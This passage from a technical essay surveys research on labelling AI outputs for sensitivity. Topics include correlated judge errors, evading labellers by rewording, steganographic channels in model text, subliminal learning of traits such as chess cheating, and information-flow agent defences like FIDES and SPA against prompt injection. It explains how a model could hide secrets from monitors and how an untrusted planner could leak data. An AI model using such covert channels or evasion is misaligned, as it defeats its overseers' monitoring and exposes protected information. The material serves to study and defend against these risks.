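independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, tested on 400 pairs, it was 0.56, and the three were worth 1.4. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, these three were right 71 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time. Voting gained nothing.

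The same figures show how much a second labeller adds. If each of two labellers is wrong with probability *e*, both are wrong with probability

*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

With an error rate of 8 per cent for each labeller and a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, both labellers are wrong on 4.8 per cent of outputs, compared with 0.64 per cent if their errors were independent. The second labeller therefore repeats about 60 per cent of the first one's mistakes.

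Labellers chosen only for low correlation can still share many errors. Hossain and colleagues' five small models, given the same kind of prompt, had a correlation of only 0.20, but each was wrong 34 per cent of the time, so two of them would both be wrong in about 16 per cent of cases. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that, in general, lower correlation need not mean fewer shared errors. It also shows that when models consistently share an error, their answers contain no contradiction for a checker to find.

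Using another developer's model did little to reduce shared errors in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different developers and at 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07, so combining the two kinds adds more independent evidence. Even a different design may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another kind of judge.

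### Secrets and missing context

Language models can recognise many kinds of sensitive document from their content. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a model labelled 95.0 per cent of a 1,000-document test set correctly, compared with 52.7 per cent for fixed text patterns. The model identified all of the confidential documents, such as military orders, while the patterns identified none. However, the model labelled only 68 per cent of the medical documents correctly.

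A model needs to know more than a document's type to determine who may read it. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) labelled 105 synthetic documents, mostly from a clinic, then had six models in seven configurations label the same documents. Each label gave a sensitivity category and listed the roles allowed to read the document. A fixed program then used the labels to decide 2,520 possible requests.

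| | Range over the seven configurations |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity category matches the original | 78% to 86% |
| List of permitted readers matches the original | 23% to 80% |
| Requests wrongly granted | 9 to 64 |
| Requests wrongly refused | 26 to 100 |
| Decisions that vary over five identical labelling runs | 13 to 124 |

One person wrote the original labels, so some mismatches may be reasonable disagreements. Such disagreements can't explain the variation between runs, which was measured by comparing each model only with itself. A majority vote over five runs did not reliably help. For Claude Sonnet 5, it produced 66 wrongful grants, more than any single run.

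Thornton and colleagues conclude that a document's content does not determine who may read it. For example, a clinic decides which roles may see a type of record, and the record need not mention that decision. A separate labeller would have the same difficulty with the port assistant's yes-or-no answer about berth 4. It would need the sources and the assistant's reasoning, but the reasoning comes from the model whose label is in doubt.

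People disagree about sensitivity too. *A Benchmark for Semantic Sensitive Information in LLMs' Outputs* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) checked GPT-4o's labels on samples of 100 answers from each model tested. GPT-4o was 95 per cent accurate on whether an answer contained sensitive statements about people or public safety, but the passages it marked overlapped with the human markings by only 55 per cent. The human annotators agreed with one another on the passages 63 per cent of the time. On company tasks, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) found that a model and a person gave the same rating of low, medium or high sensitivity in 60 per cent of cases. Reviewers sided with the person in 17 of the 24 disputes.

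### Automated review of government records

Researchers can run realistic tests on the large archives of government documents that officials have already labelled. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used 16,000 leaked US diplomatic cables. A simple word-based classifier reached 99 per cent accuracy on the raw cables, but it relied mostly on leftover markings, such as "(S)" for Secret at the start of a paragraph. On a set with these markings removed, its accuracy was 86 per cent. The best model, a small language model called BERT, reached 89 per cent on the cleaned set and missed about 13 per cent of the sensitive cables. An assistant's paraphrase would normally drop such markings, so the results on the cleaned set better indicate how accurately a classifier would label the assistant's output.

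*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested newer models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House records. The task was to find sentences that US law lets agencies withhold because they reveal internal deliberation. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the small model Qwen3.5 9B found 80 per cent of them and was right about 54 per cent of the sentences it flagged. Adding a critic and a judge to the same setup cut the share it found to 46 per cent.

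The most encouraging results come from the US State Department, which trained a classifier on its reviewers' past decisions about whether to declassify 25-year-old cables. On more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the classifier agreed with human reviewers about 96 per cent of the time, according to Government Executive (2023). Jeffery Charlston, the official in charge of the reviews, wrote in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that the classifier's decisions to release were correct 99.29 per cent of the time and its decisions to withhold 81.43 per cent. Of the 121,536 cables from 1998, the classifier cleared 72,891, withheld 1,427 and left 47,218 undecided.

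If the same error rate held for 1998, about 520 of the cleared cables should have stayed classified. People review the cables the classifier leaves undecided and a random sample of the others, and the department retrains the classifier as topics and sensitivities change. The US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the classifier had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume for human reviewers by 80 per cent. The task suits automation unusually well because the documents are uniform, the classifier can learn from years of human decisions, and hard cases can be left to people. The diplomats who wrote the cables also weren't trying to get them past a classifier.

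### When sensitive outputs are rare

When few items are sensitive, a model can be highly accurate and still miss many of them. Thornton and colleagues also gave their models 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The best model was right on 87.8 per cent, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. A model that never recognised a prohibited disclosure could have scored as high as 90.7 per cent.

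Suppose an assistant produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are sensitive. A labeller catches 95 per cent of the sensitive outputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The table compares this with a test set in which half the outputs are sensitive.

| | Test set: 5,000 of 10,000 sensitive | In use: 10 of 10,000 sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive outputs caught | 4,750 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99.9 |
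| Total alerts | 4,800 | 109.4 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 99% | 8.7% |
| F1, out of 100 | 97 | 16 |

The labeller is equally good in both columns. In use, a reviewer has to read about 109 alerts to find 9 or 10 sensitive outputs, and the labeller misses one sensitive output in every 20,000 outputs on average. That may be worthwhile, since reading 109 outputs is far easier than reading 10,000. But a reviewer who finds that eleven in twelve alerts are false may start to dismiss them.

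Requiring two labellers to agree before raising an alert would cut false alarms from 100 to 1 if their errors were independent, but about 56 would remain if their false alarms correlated at 0.56, as errors did among the three leading models.

### When the author chooses the wording

All these figures are averages over texts whose authors were not trying to avoid that particular labeller. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that text *x* appears in the test, among sensitive texts, and let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the labeller flags it and 0 if it doesn't. The detection rate is

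*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) *d*(*x*)

An author who wants to get past the labeller searches for a text with *d*(*x*) = 0 rather than drawing texts from *P*. Every use of that text is a miss, even if *D* is 95 per cent. If each rewording had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, 60 attempts would produce at least one success about 95 per cent of the time. Real rewordings are not independent, but an author can learn from failures, which makes the search faster than random guessing.

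Anyone can run this search against Qwen3Guard in private, because its developers have released it for download. They acknowledge that paraphrase, obfuscation and manipulated context may get past it. If the labeller is a copy of the assistant, an uncooperative assistant may not need to search, because it can consider how it would label the text.

Training can produce a similar effect without any intent to deceive. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for answers that Qwen3Guard classified as safe. Refusing was an easy way to earn the reward, so the trained model refused 96.6 per cent of requests. Another model rated 99.7 per cent of its answers safe. If harmful answers earn some other reward, training could instead favour wordings that the guard model fails to flag.

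Testers can search for such wordings, and each one they find shows a weakness they can repair. A failed search doesn't set an upper limit on the miss rate, because the author may search longer or know the labeller better than the testers do. Searching over wordings also can't detect information that an author hides where no reader of the text can see it.

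## How much information harmless-looking text can hide

Suppose the port assistant has read the Secret file and then writes a 200-token summary of the public notice. Every statement in the summary comes from the notice, so a careful labeller marks it Unclassified. But if the assistant and an outsider share a code, the outsider may be able to read the sailing day from the assistant's choice of words. In that case, the labeller has judged the meaning of the text correctly but missed the sailing day hidden in its wording. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking content is called steganography.

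### The prisoners' problem

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) traces the scientific study of hidden messages to 1983, when Simmons posed the problem as a story about two prisoners. Alice and Bob want to plan an escape, but the warden reads everything they send each other. If the warden notices a code or an encrypted message, both go into solitary confinement. Encryption would hide what a message means but not that it is secret, so they need messages that pass for ordinary letters. In a labelling system, the assistant is Alice, the outsider is Bob and the labeller is the warden.

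Cachin gave a mathematical definition of "pass for ordinary letters", in what *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes as perhaps the first information-theoretic approach to the problem. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an innocent sender writes message *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. The definition uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

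*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

If *D* is zero, no test can distinguish the two kinds of message, however much computing power the warden has. A warden who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least a fraction 2^(−*D*) of guilty senders, which is 93 per cent when *D* = 0.1. But *D* adds up across independent messages. If the warden judges a hundred such messages together, *D* is 10 and the minimum fraction missed falls to about one in a thousand.

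This warden only reads messages and knows how often innocent senders write each one. The 2008 paper shows that some assumptions about the source of ordinary text are unavoidable. These assumptions are hard to meet for language models. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that learning what a model's innocent reasoning looks like requires a sample of it, and choosing that sample requires already knowing which texts are innocent.

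Hopper and colleagues considered a warden with realistic computing power. They proved that undetectable steganography exists if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof for their main scheme makes three further assumptions:

- Alice and Bob share a secret key.
- Alice can draw random samples of ordinary messages, continuing from any point in the conversation, as often as she needs.
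- Each block of the message is unpredictable enough that no single version of it has a probability of one half or more.

In 2002, Hopper and colleagues called the sampling assumption the weakest point of their constructions. It was doubtful for human writers, who cannot rewrite an email with no memory of the first attempt. It suits language models rather well, because software can return a model to any point in a text and sample again.

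Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, restate the theorem in terms of detectors. For any efficient detector, there is a scheme, possibly a slow one, for hiding information in messages that the detector flags hardly more often than ordinary text. Against such a scheme, a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary message in a thousand would catch about one in a thousand of the messages that hide information. This limit applies to any separate labeller that sees only the text and has realistic computing power, however capable it is. But the theorem doesn't show that a language model can carry out such a scheme while writing normally.

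### Counting the spare bits

The amount that fits into a text depends on how much freedom the writer has. Entropy measures this freedom. If the possible next tokens have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy of the choice is

*H* = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*)

When only one token is possible, the entropy *H* is zero and the choice can hide no information. Two equally likely tokens give one bit, and four give two bits. If one token has a probability of 90 per cent and another has 10 per cent, the choice can hide only 0.47 bits on average, because a writer who picked the rarer token half the time would soon look odd. In "Berth 7 is … until Friday", the words "open", "free", "available" and "vacant" all fit, and a labeller has no reason to object to any of them.

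Rinberg and colleagues prove that no scheme can reliably send more bits than the entropy of the text it produces. They add that existing schemes for language models come close to this maximum.

A 200-token reply with one spare bit per token can therefore hide up to 200 bits. That is enough for a 128-bit encryption key with 72 bits left over, whereas the sailing day needs only three. Whether such a channel exceeds the Orange Book's limits depends on how often the assistant replies:

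| One 200-token reply every | Hidden bits per second | Orange Book guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 | 20 times the rate it accepts in most settings |
| 1 minute | 3.3 | More than three times that rate |
| 3 minutes 20 seconds | 1 | At that rate |
| 33 minutes 20 seconds | 0.1 | Above this, the system should be able to record use of the channel |

At one message a minute, the wording can carry 200 times as much information as the choice between sending a harmless message and withholding it. But exact quotations leave almost no room for hidden information, and a system that allows only a few possible answers limits each one to a few bits.

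Hidden information is a greater problem for secrecy labels than for safety labels. Many valuable secrets are short, while dangerous instructions may run to pages. Sending a page that compresses to 6,000 bits would take 30 replies hiding 200 bits each, and the recipient would need the key to decode them. A stranger who tricks a chatbot into helping usually hasn't agreed on a key with it.

### Re-running the model to check the server

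Rinberg and colleagues wanted to stop an attacker from smuggling out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) inside its ordinary responses. They assume the attacker controls the server that runs the model and can alter every outgoing response. An outside partner can send any prompts and choose the sampling settings. The attacker can't tamper with the logs or the checking server, can't predict which responses that server will check, and can't signal through side channels such as timing.

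Their test relies on the way software samples from a model. A starting number called the seed determines all the "random" choices, so an honest server given the same prompt and seed should produce nearly the same text. The test has four steps:

1. A trusted log records each prompt, response and seed.
2. A separate server picks responses at random and runs a trusted copy of the model over them with the same seeds.
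3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server was to choose that token, allowing for small differences in arithmetic between machines.
4. It flags tokens that are too unlikely.

Checking is cheaper than writing, because the server can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel.

Fixing the seed removes most of the spare entropy. In the experiments, an honest model could have produced a different token at only about 2 per cent of positions. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a simplified model that assumes two options at each of these positions and a receiver who doesn't know the seed. Under these assumptions, the text can hide roughly 0.02 bits per token, or 4 bits in a 200-token reply.

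They also calculated an upper limit on hidden data from the tokens that their checker would accept. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, an attacker could use less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing data. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days, compared with about one day without the check. The false-positive rate is unclear, because the paper gives it as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻² per cent in another.

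A 200-fold slowdown helps a lot when the secret is a terabyte long, but much less when it is the naval vessel's sailing day, which 4 bits are enough to reveal. A more basic limit for self-labelling is that the test only shows whether the server ran the model faithfully. If the model itself picks words that leak a secret, the trusted copy will make the same choices and the check will pass. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude leaks that are the model's intended behaviour.

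### What current models can do

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash a short private message, an ordinary task such as travel advice, and a rule for hiding the message in the answer. The three models wrote 7,200 texts in all. Earlier studies usually counted an attempt as a success when a second model recovered the message. That measure combines two skills, because a failure could mean that the first model hid nothing or that the second missed the hidden message.

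Tailor and colleagues separated the two with a fixed program that knew each message and checked whether the text contained it. In 168 texts, the message was there but the reading model failed to find it. In 706 texts, the program found the message in a form that the instructions had not spelled out. Gemini wrote 675 of these, more than a quarter of all its texts. The same checks found nothing when the researchers paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidences.

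The models also differed greatly in how well they recovered hidden messages. On one set of 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. On another set of 72 texts, Claude recovered 5 messages without instructions on how to extract them and 57 with instructions. A labeller may therefore miss a hidden message because it doesn't know how to extract it. A model can also give the right message without reading all of it from the text. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini still gave the original message 44 times, perhaps because it was guessing a plausible word from partial evidence.

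All these models hid messages because someone asked them to. Anwar and colleagues call current models' steganographic abilities "nascent". They cite studies that induced hidden codes by prompting, fine-tuning, or training a model against an overseer. The behaviour emerged more spontaneously in the last case, so a developer who penalises a model for visible violations could accidentally encourage hidden ones. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) includes work on deliberately compromised models, which can pass short secrets in natural-looking text.

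The evidence that models hide information this way unprompted is much weaker. Anwar and colleagues show a passage of strangely worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording was harmless or an attempt at a code. Treating the weak evidence as reassuring for long would be unwise, because Tailor's three models were not their developers' strongest.

### Measuring hidden information by its effects

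Since the text alone may reveal nothing, Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what different readers can do with it. Their definition compares a receiver, who may know the code, with a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the text. Let *I*(receiver) and *I*(sentinel) be the amounts by which the text improves their scores. The steganographic gap is

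Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel)

and dividing it by *I*(receiver) gives the share of the useful information that only the receiver can use.

In the port example, the task could be to name the sailing day. Without the assistant's summary, both readers guess correctly one time in seven, or 14 per cent. If the summary raises the receiver's score to 95 per cent and the sentinel's to 20 per cent, the gains are 81 and 6 points. The gap is 75 points, so 93 per cent (75/81) of the useful information is hidden from the sentinel.

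Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they trained to track coin flips using private code words. The share was 0.92 when the sentinel had no training in the code, and about zero when the sentinel was the same model as the receiver. Giving a sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap, partly because the sentinel sometimes worked out the code.

The measure needs a receiver that the auditor can test. That is easy when the concern is a model leaving notes for itself in its own reasoning, the main case Anwar and colleagues study, but much harder when the receiver is an unknown outsider with a secret key. The auditor also has to choose the right task. In one experiment, the same encoded texts showed almost no gap on a task about sums but a large gap on a task about whether the model had noticed it was being tested, so an auditor who used only the sums would have missed the hidden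 information.

A gap of zero doesn't make a text safe to release either. In a loan experiment, a model's preferred decision depended on the applicant's nationality, and the model learned to write summaries that conveyed this decision without mentioning nationality. The gap was not positive because any capable reader could pick up the cue, so the summaries were not steganographic by this definition. But a label based only on the facts they stated would still have left out what they conveyed.

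### Subliminal learning

Text can also carry information that nobody tried to hide. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broad misbehaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way.

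A label such as "harmless numbers" would be accurate for a person reading those sequences but wrong for a developer who wanted to know whether they were safe to train on. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the basic result. They also trained a simple classifier to tell one biased teacher's numbers from a neutral model's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

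The effect varied a lot. When the teacher favoured one politician, the share of a Qwen student's answers naming him rose from 0.06 per cent to about 78 per cent. For some animals, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured the animal made the student choose it less often, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. Limiting the teacher to single digits made transmission stronger, contrary to what van der Weijden and colleagues expected. Entropy doesn't rule this out, because ten random digits can carry about 33 bits, so 10,000 training examples of ten digits each can carry about 330,000 bits.

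In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model chose wolves 50 per cent of the time when its standing instructions matched those used in training and 13 per cent when the researchers removed them, compared with 9 per cent for the original model.

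More serious traits can pass between models too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained students on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students answered in French for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for the others, although their training data contained neither names nor French. A model that mislabels its output when a prompt contains a secret phrase might pass on that habit similarly.

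Both of those results used the teacher's probabilities for each token, which hold more information than the finished text. With the text alone, passing on the French habit took 50 times as much data, and the habit was weaker. All the students were also trained with LoRA, so the objection from Nief's team remains unresolved.

Transfer seems to require closely related models. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass a letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model, the skill did not transfer. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the student picks up a direction in the model's internal activity that is partly specific to each model. So a label for training data should at least record which model wrote the data. Gisler and colleagues likewise suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it.

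### Paraphrasing as a countermeasure

If the hidden information is in the choice of words, an obvious remedy is to have another model rewrite the text. Hopper and colleagues recount that censors tried a version of this in the Second World War, sometimes deleting innocent-looking sentences at random to destroy any hidden messages. A paraphraser that replaces every optional word choice with its own can remove most of the 200 spare bits in the port assistant's reply.

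Paraphrasing can't remove information carried by the meaning. If the Secret file led the assistant to mention berth 7 and leave out berth 4, a faithful paraphrase will do the same. Some codes also survive rewording. Hopper and colleagues proved that steganography can withstand a warden who alters messages, provided the warden can make only limited changes, and Anwar and colleagues cite paraphrase-resistant schemes for language models.

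Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser on the coin-flip texts. They rewarded it for reducing the steganographic gap and penalized it if the receiver's answer changed. It nearly closed the gap, mainly by making the hidden content readable to the sentinel. A paraphraser trained only on the task and on preserving the receiver's answers did not. This is promising for monitoring, but the training needed access to the receiver, and the task was very simple.

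The paraphraser has to be trustworthy as well. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase sentences, and kept only the paraphrases that a second model judged faithful. A student model trained on them became up to 19 points more likely to name that animal. For dolphins, the effect was almost as large when the sentences insulted dolphins. The experiment shows that asking an untrusted model to reword its own output is no protection. It doesn't show whether a neutral paraphraser would have removed the bias, because the biased model did the paraphrasing.

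Paraphrasing has drawbacks even when it works. It requires an extra model run for every output, and Anwar and colleagues note that a paraphraser may remove legitimate reasoning steps. Contracts, computer code and quotations often depend on exact wording, so rewriting can make them wrong or useless. Rewording also breaks any cryptographic seal on the original.

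## Agent systems that compute labels from what the model has read

A labeller that reads the port assistant's summary can miss a sailing day hidden in its wording. Software can avoid this problem by tracking what the assistant has read instead of examining the wording. It gives each output the join of the labels on everything in the model's context, the text the model is working from. If the Secret file is in the context, the software labels the summary Secret, however harmless it looks, without relying on the model to label it.

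Researchers have built several agent systems that compute labels from what the model has read, mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads. One example is FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft.

### The planning loop in FIDES

An agent runs in a loop. A language model, the planner, reads the conversation so far and either answers or proposes a tool call, such as opening a file or sending an email. Ordinary software makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the planner again.

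Costa and colleagues give every item in the conversation two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it is trusted, meaning that it comes from a source an attacker can't tamper with. When items are combined, only people allowed to read all of them may read the result, and the result is trusted only if all of them are. Whatever the planner writes gets the combined labels of the whole conversation, because the software can't determine which parts influenced the output.

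Before each tool call, the loop checks these labels against a policy. One basic policy allows a consequential action only if all the data that influenced it is trusted. Another allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read all the data in it.

Suppose an officer asks the assistant to post a summary of the port authority's notice on a public board and to send a cleared colleague a memo based on both the notice and the Secret file. The notice is public but untrusted, since an outsider could have edited the page. Once the assistant has fetched both documents, its context is untrusted and Secret. The loop blocks the summary because the public may not read Secret material. Under the first policy, it also blocks the memo, because an instruction planted in the notice might have caused the assistant to send it.

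FIDES avoids this by hiding some results from the planner. When a tool returns a result whose label would raise the label of the context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, such as "#read_notice_0". The planner can use the name in a later tool call. The software then fills in the contents, with their original label, just before the policy check.

| Step | Context label if the planner sees everything | Context label if results are hidden |
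|---|---|---|
| Officer makes the request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| Assistant fetches the notice | Untrusted, public | Trusted, public |
| Assistant fetches the Secret file | Untrusted, Secret | Trusted, public |

FIDES uses a second, "quarantined" model with no tools to read and summarise the documents. This model reads only the variables the planner names, and the software stores its answer in a new variable labelled with the join of those variables' labels. The summary of the notice is now labelled public, which is correct because neither model had seen the Secret file when it wrote or requested the summary. The memo is labelled Secret, and the loop will send it to the cleared colleague if the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message. A yes-or-no answer about berth 4 is labelled Secret if the quarantined model read the Secret file, even if the notice alone would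 have been enough to answer the question.

If the planner can't choose its next step without seeing a result, it can open the variable that holds the result, but the context takes on the variable's label from that point on.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also separates a planner from a quarantined model, but its planner writes a complete program in advance, from the user's request alone, and an interpreter then runs it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) explains that each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and that each tool has its own policy about those records. Such policies can express rules that a simple ordering of labels can't, but the guarantee depends on every policy being written correctly.

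Unlike CaMeL's planner, the planner in FIDES can change its plan after seeing a tool's result, though this leads to a higher label. An officer who says "do whatever the notice requires" needs a system like FIDES, because nobody can write the plan before reading the notice.

### What the AgentDojo tests found

AgentDojo is a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with planted instructions meant to make the agent do something else. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o as the planner. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, by their own count, and the average share of tasks completed across the four settings without attacks.

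| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain planner, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Plain planner with checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped the attacks on both FIDES and the plain planner. Hiding results let FIDES complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. With checks off, FIDES did worse than the plain planner, by 23.7 points with GPT-4o and 6.3 points with o1. GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use the quarantined model.

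The zero differs from AgentDojo's own scoring, which counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected these by hand and found that AgentDojo had counted some actions that the software had blocked and others that the policy allowed. They also excluded attacks that only changed the text of an answer, so a poisoned notice could still produce a false summary.

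The labels also gave the defence an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. This allows a clean comparison between planners, but a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

The tests provide less evidence about secrecy because, in these runs, the software hid only untrusted results and left confidential ones visible to the planner. The policies then had to prevent any improper disclosure.

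### Newer systems

SPA, from August 2026, combines a fixed plan with labels in the style of FIDES. The planner writes the whole plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Before any tool runs, a checker works out the label of every value and rejects the plan if any step would break a policy. The planner gets no second attempt, so it can't use rejections to search for a plan that gets past the checker.

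The checker also labels decisions. If a plan contains the instruction "if the vessel sails on Wednesday, post that berth 7 is open", every step in both branches inherits the file's Secret label, so the checker refuses the post. SPA stores results for later requests but shows the planner only a description of each one. A stored result keeps its original label when a later plan retrieves it.

With GPT-5.4-nano as the planner, Girrens and Wang report no successful attacks in 949 attempts on AgentDojo. Fixing the plan in advance accounted for nearly all of this protection, since only four attacks succeeded without the label checks. Adding the checks stopped those four but cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. About half of all runs ended with the checker rejecting the plan, usually because untrusted data would have reached a tool that required trusted data. On AgentDojo,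 the checks seem to add too little security to justify the lost tasks, but the benchmark's attacks mostly try to redirect the agent, which a fixed plan already prevents. An attacker who changes the account number on an invoice doesn't need to redirect the agent, and only the label checks would catch that change.

When the system rejects an action, it can ask a person for approval instead of failing the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair because they gave protected agents no human help, while the unprotected agents would, in practice, need a person to approve every consequential action. Kolluri's team therefore counted approvals. Over the tasks each completed with o3-mini, a plain agent needed 48.2 approvals, a plain agent with label checks needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

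The paper's own agent, Prudentia, adds to FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid violations. Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks with no approvals, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document before opening it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once rather than approve ten actions.

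Kolluri and colleagues considered letting the agent ask for a lower secrecy label in the same way but decided against it. They argue that whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each disclosure separately. Treating the two requests differently is sensible, because vouching for the port's notice is a claim about the notice, whereas declaring the sailing date public would permit every later use of it.

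### If the planner is not trusted

None of these experiments tested a planner that tried to leak information. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted, as do Kolluri and colleagues, and Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures that arise independently of information flow. The designs still show what an uncooperative planner could and couldn't do.

If the software hides the Secret file from the planner, the planner's choice of words contains no information about the sailing day, so the planner can't use the 200 spare bits in a 200-token reply to leak it. The quarantined model has read the file, but its output stays labelled Secret. This protection works whatever the planner's goals are, as long as the software hides secret data as well as untrusted data and the planner didn't learn the secret in training.

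The usual policies are a bigger problem. In the scheme that Kolluri and colleagues use, a tool may send data out if either the decision to send comes from a trusted context or every recipient may read the data. Hiding the notice keeps the context trusted, so an uncooperative planner could email the variable containing the Secret file to anybody, and the software would treat this as an intentional release. Against such a planner, the check on recipients has to apply every time.

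Even that check leaves a gap in FIDES. Suppose the assistant stores eight public paragraphs from the notice as separate variables, then opens the Secret file. If it then writes "Berth 7 is open", that text is labeled Secret and the loop will refuse to post it. But the stored paragraphs keep their public labels, and the recipient check uses the label of the text being sent. The planner can therefore choose which of the eight to post, and that choice carries three bits, enough to encode the sailing day. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which permits this leak.

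SPA labels decisions, so it would refuse the equivalent plan. A small channel seems to remain because SPA stops a plan when a step fails. If a step failed for some sailing days but not others, the sailing day would determine whether a later public post appears.

### Who enforces the policy

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) attacked an assistant that had to enforce the rules itself, under instructions to seek consent whenever somebody requested private information. In one attack, an outsider shares a page that mixes true and invented records and asks the assistant to tidy it up. The assistant deletes the invented records, leaving only the true ones. It writes nothing private and does not treat the task as a request for information, so it never applies the consent rule. This attack and two others extracted between 43.8 and 75.6 per cent of the private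 items, compared with at most 3 per cent for the attacks that the instructions were designed to resist.

For example, a shared page at a port could list seven possible sailing days and contain a request to delete the wrong ones. If the assistant had read a Secret file containing the sailing day, its six deletions would reveal that day, but a labeller that read only the edits would find no secret in them. A label computed from the context would be Secret, because the assistant had read the file before it made the edits.

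FIDES enforces its policy outside the model. Costa and colleagues describe a loop that computes the labels and runs the policy check before every tool call, and the planner can't skip it. The planner decides which calls to propose and which variables to open, and opening a variable raises the label. The AgentDojo results are consistent with this, since 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES with the checks off and none with them on.

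Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal, which puts enforcement outside the model by intercepting every attempt to write or share. It cut leakage to between 0 and 3.3 per cent across their tests, and the assistant still completed 72.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best of the other defences. FlowSeal relies on a language model only to decide whether a proposed output reveals a protected record. This separate model compares the output with the record without seeing the conversation, so it isn't exposed to the outsider's framing, but it can still make mistakes.

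### A noninterference theorem for agents

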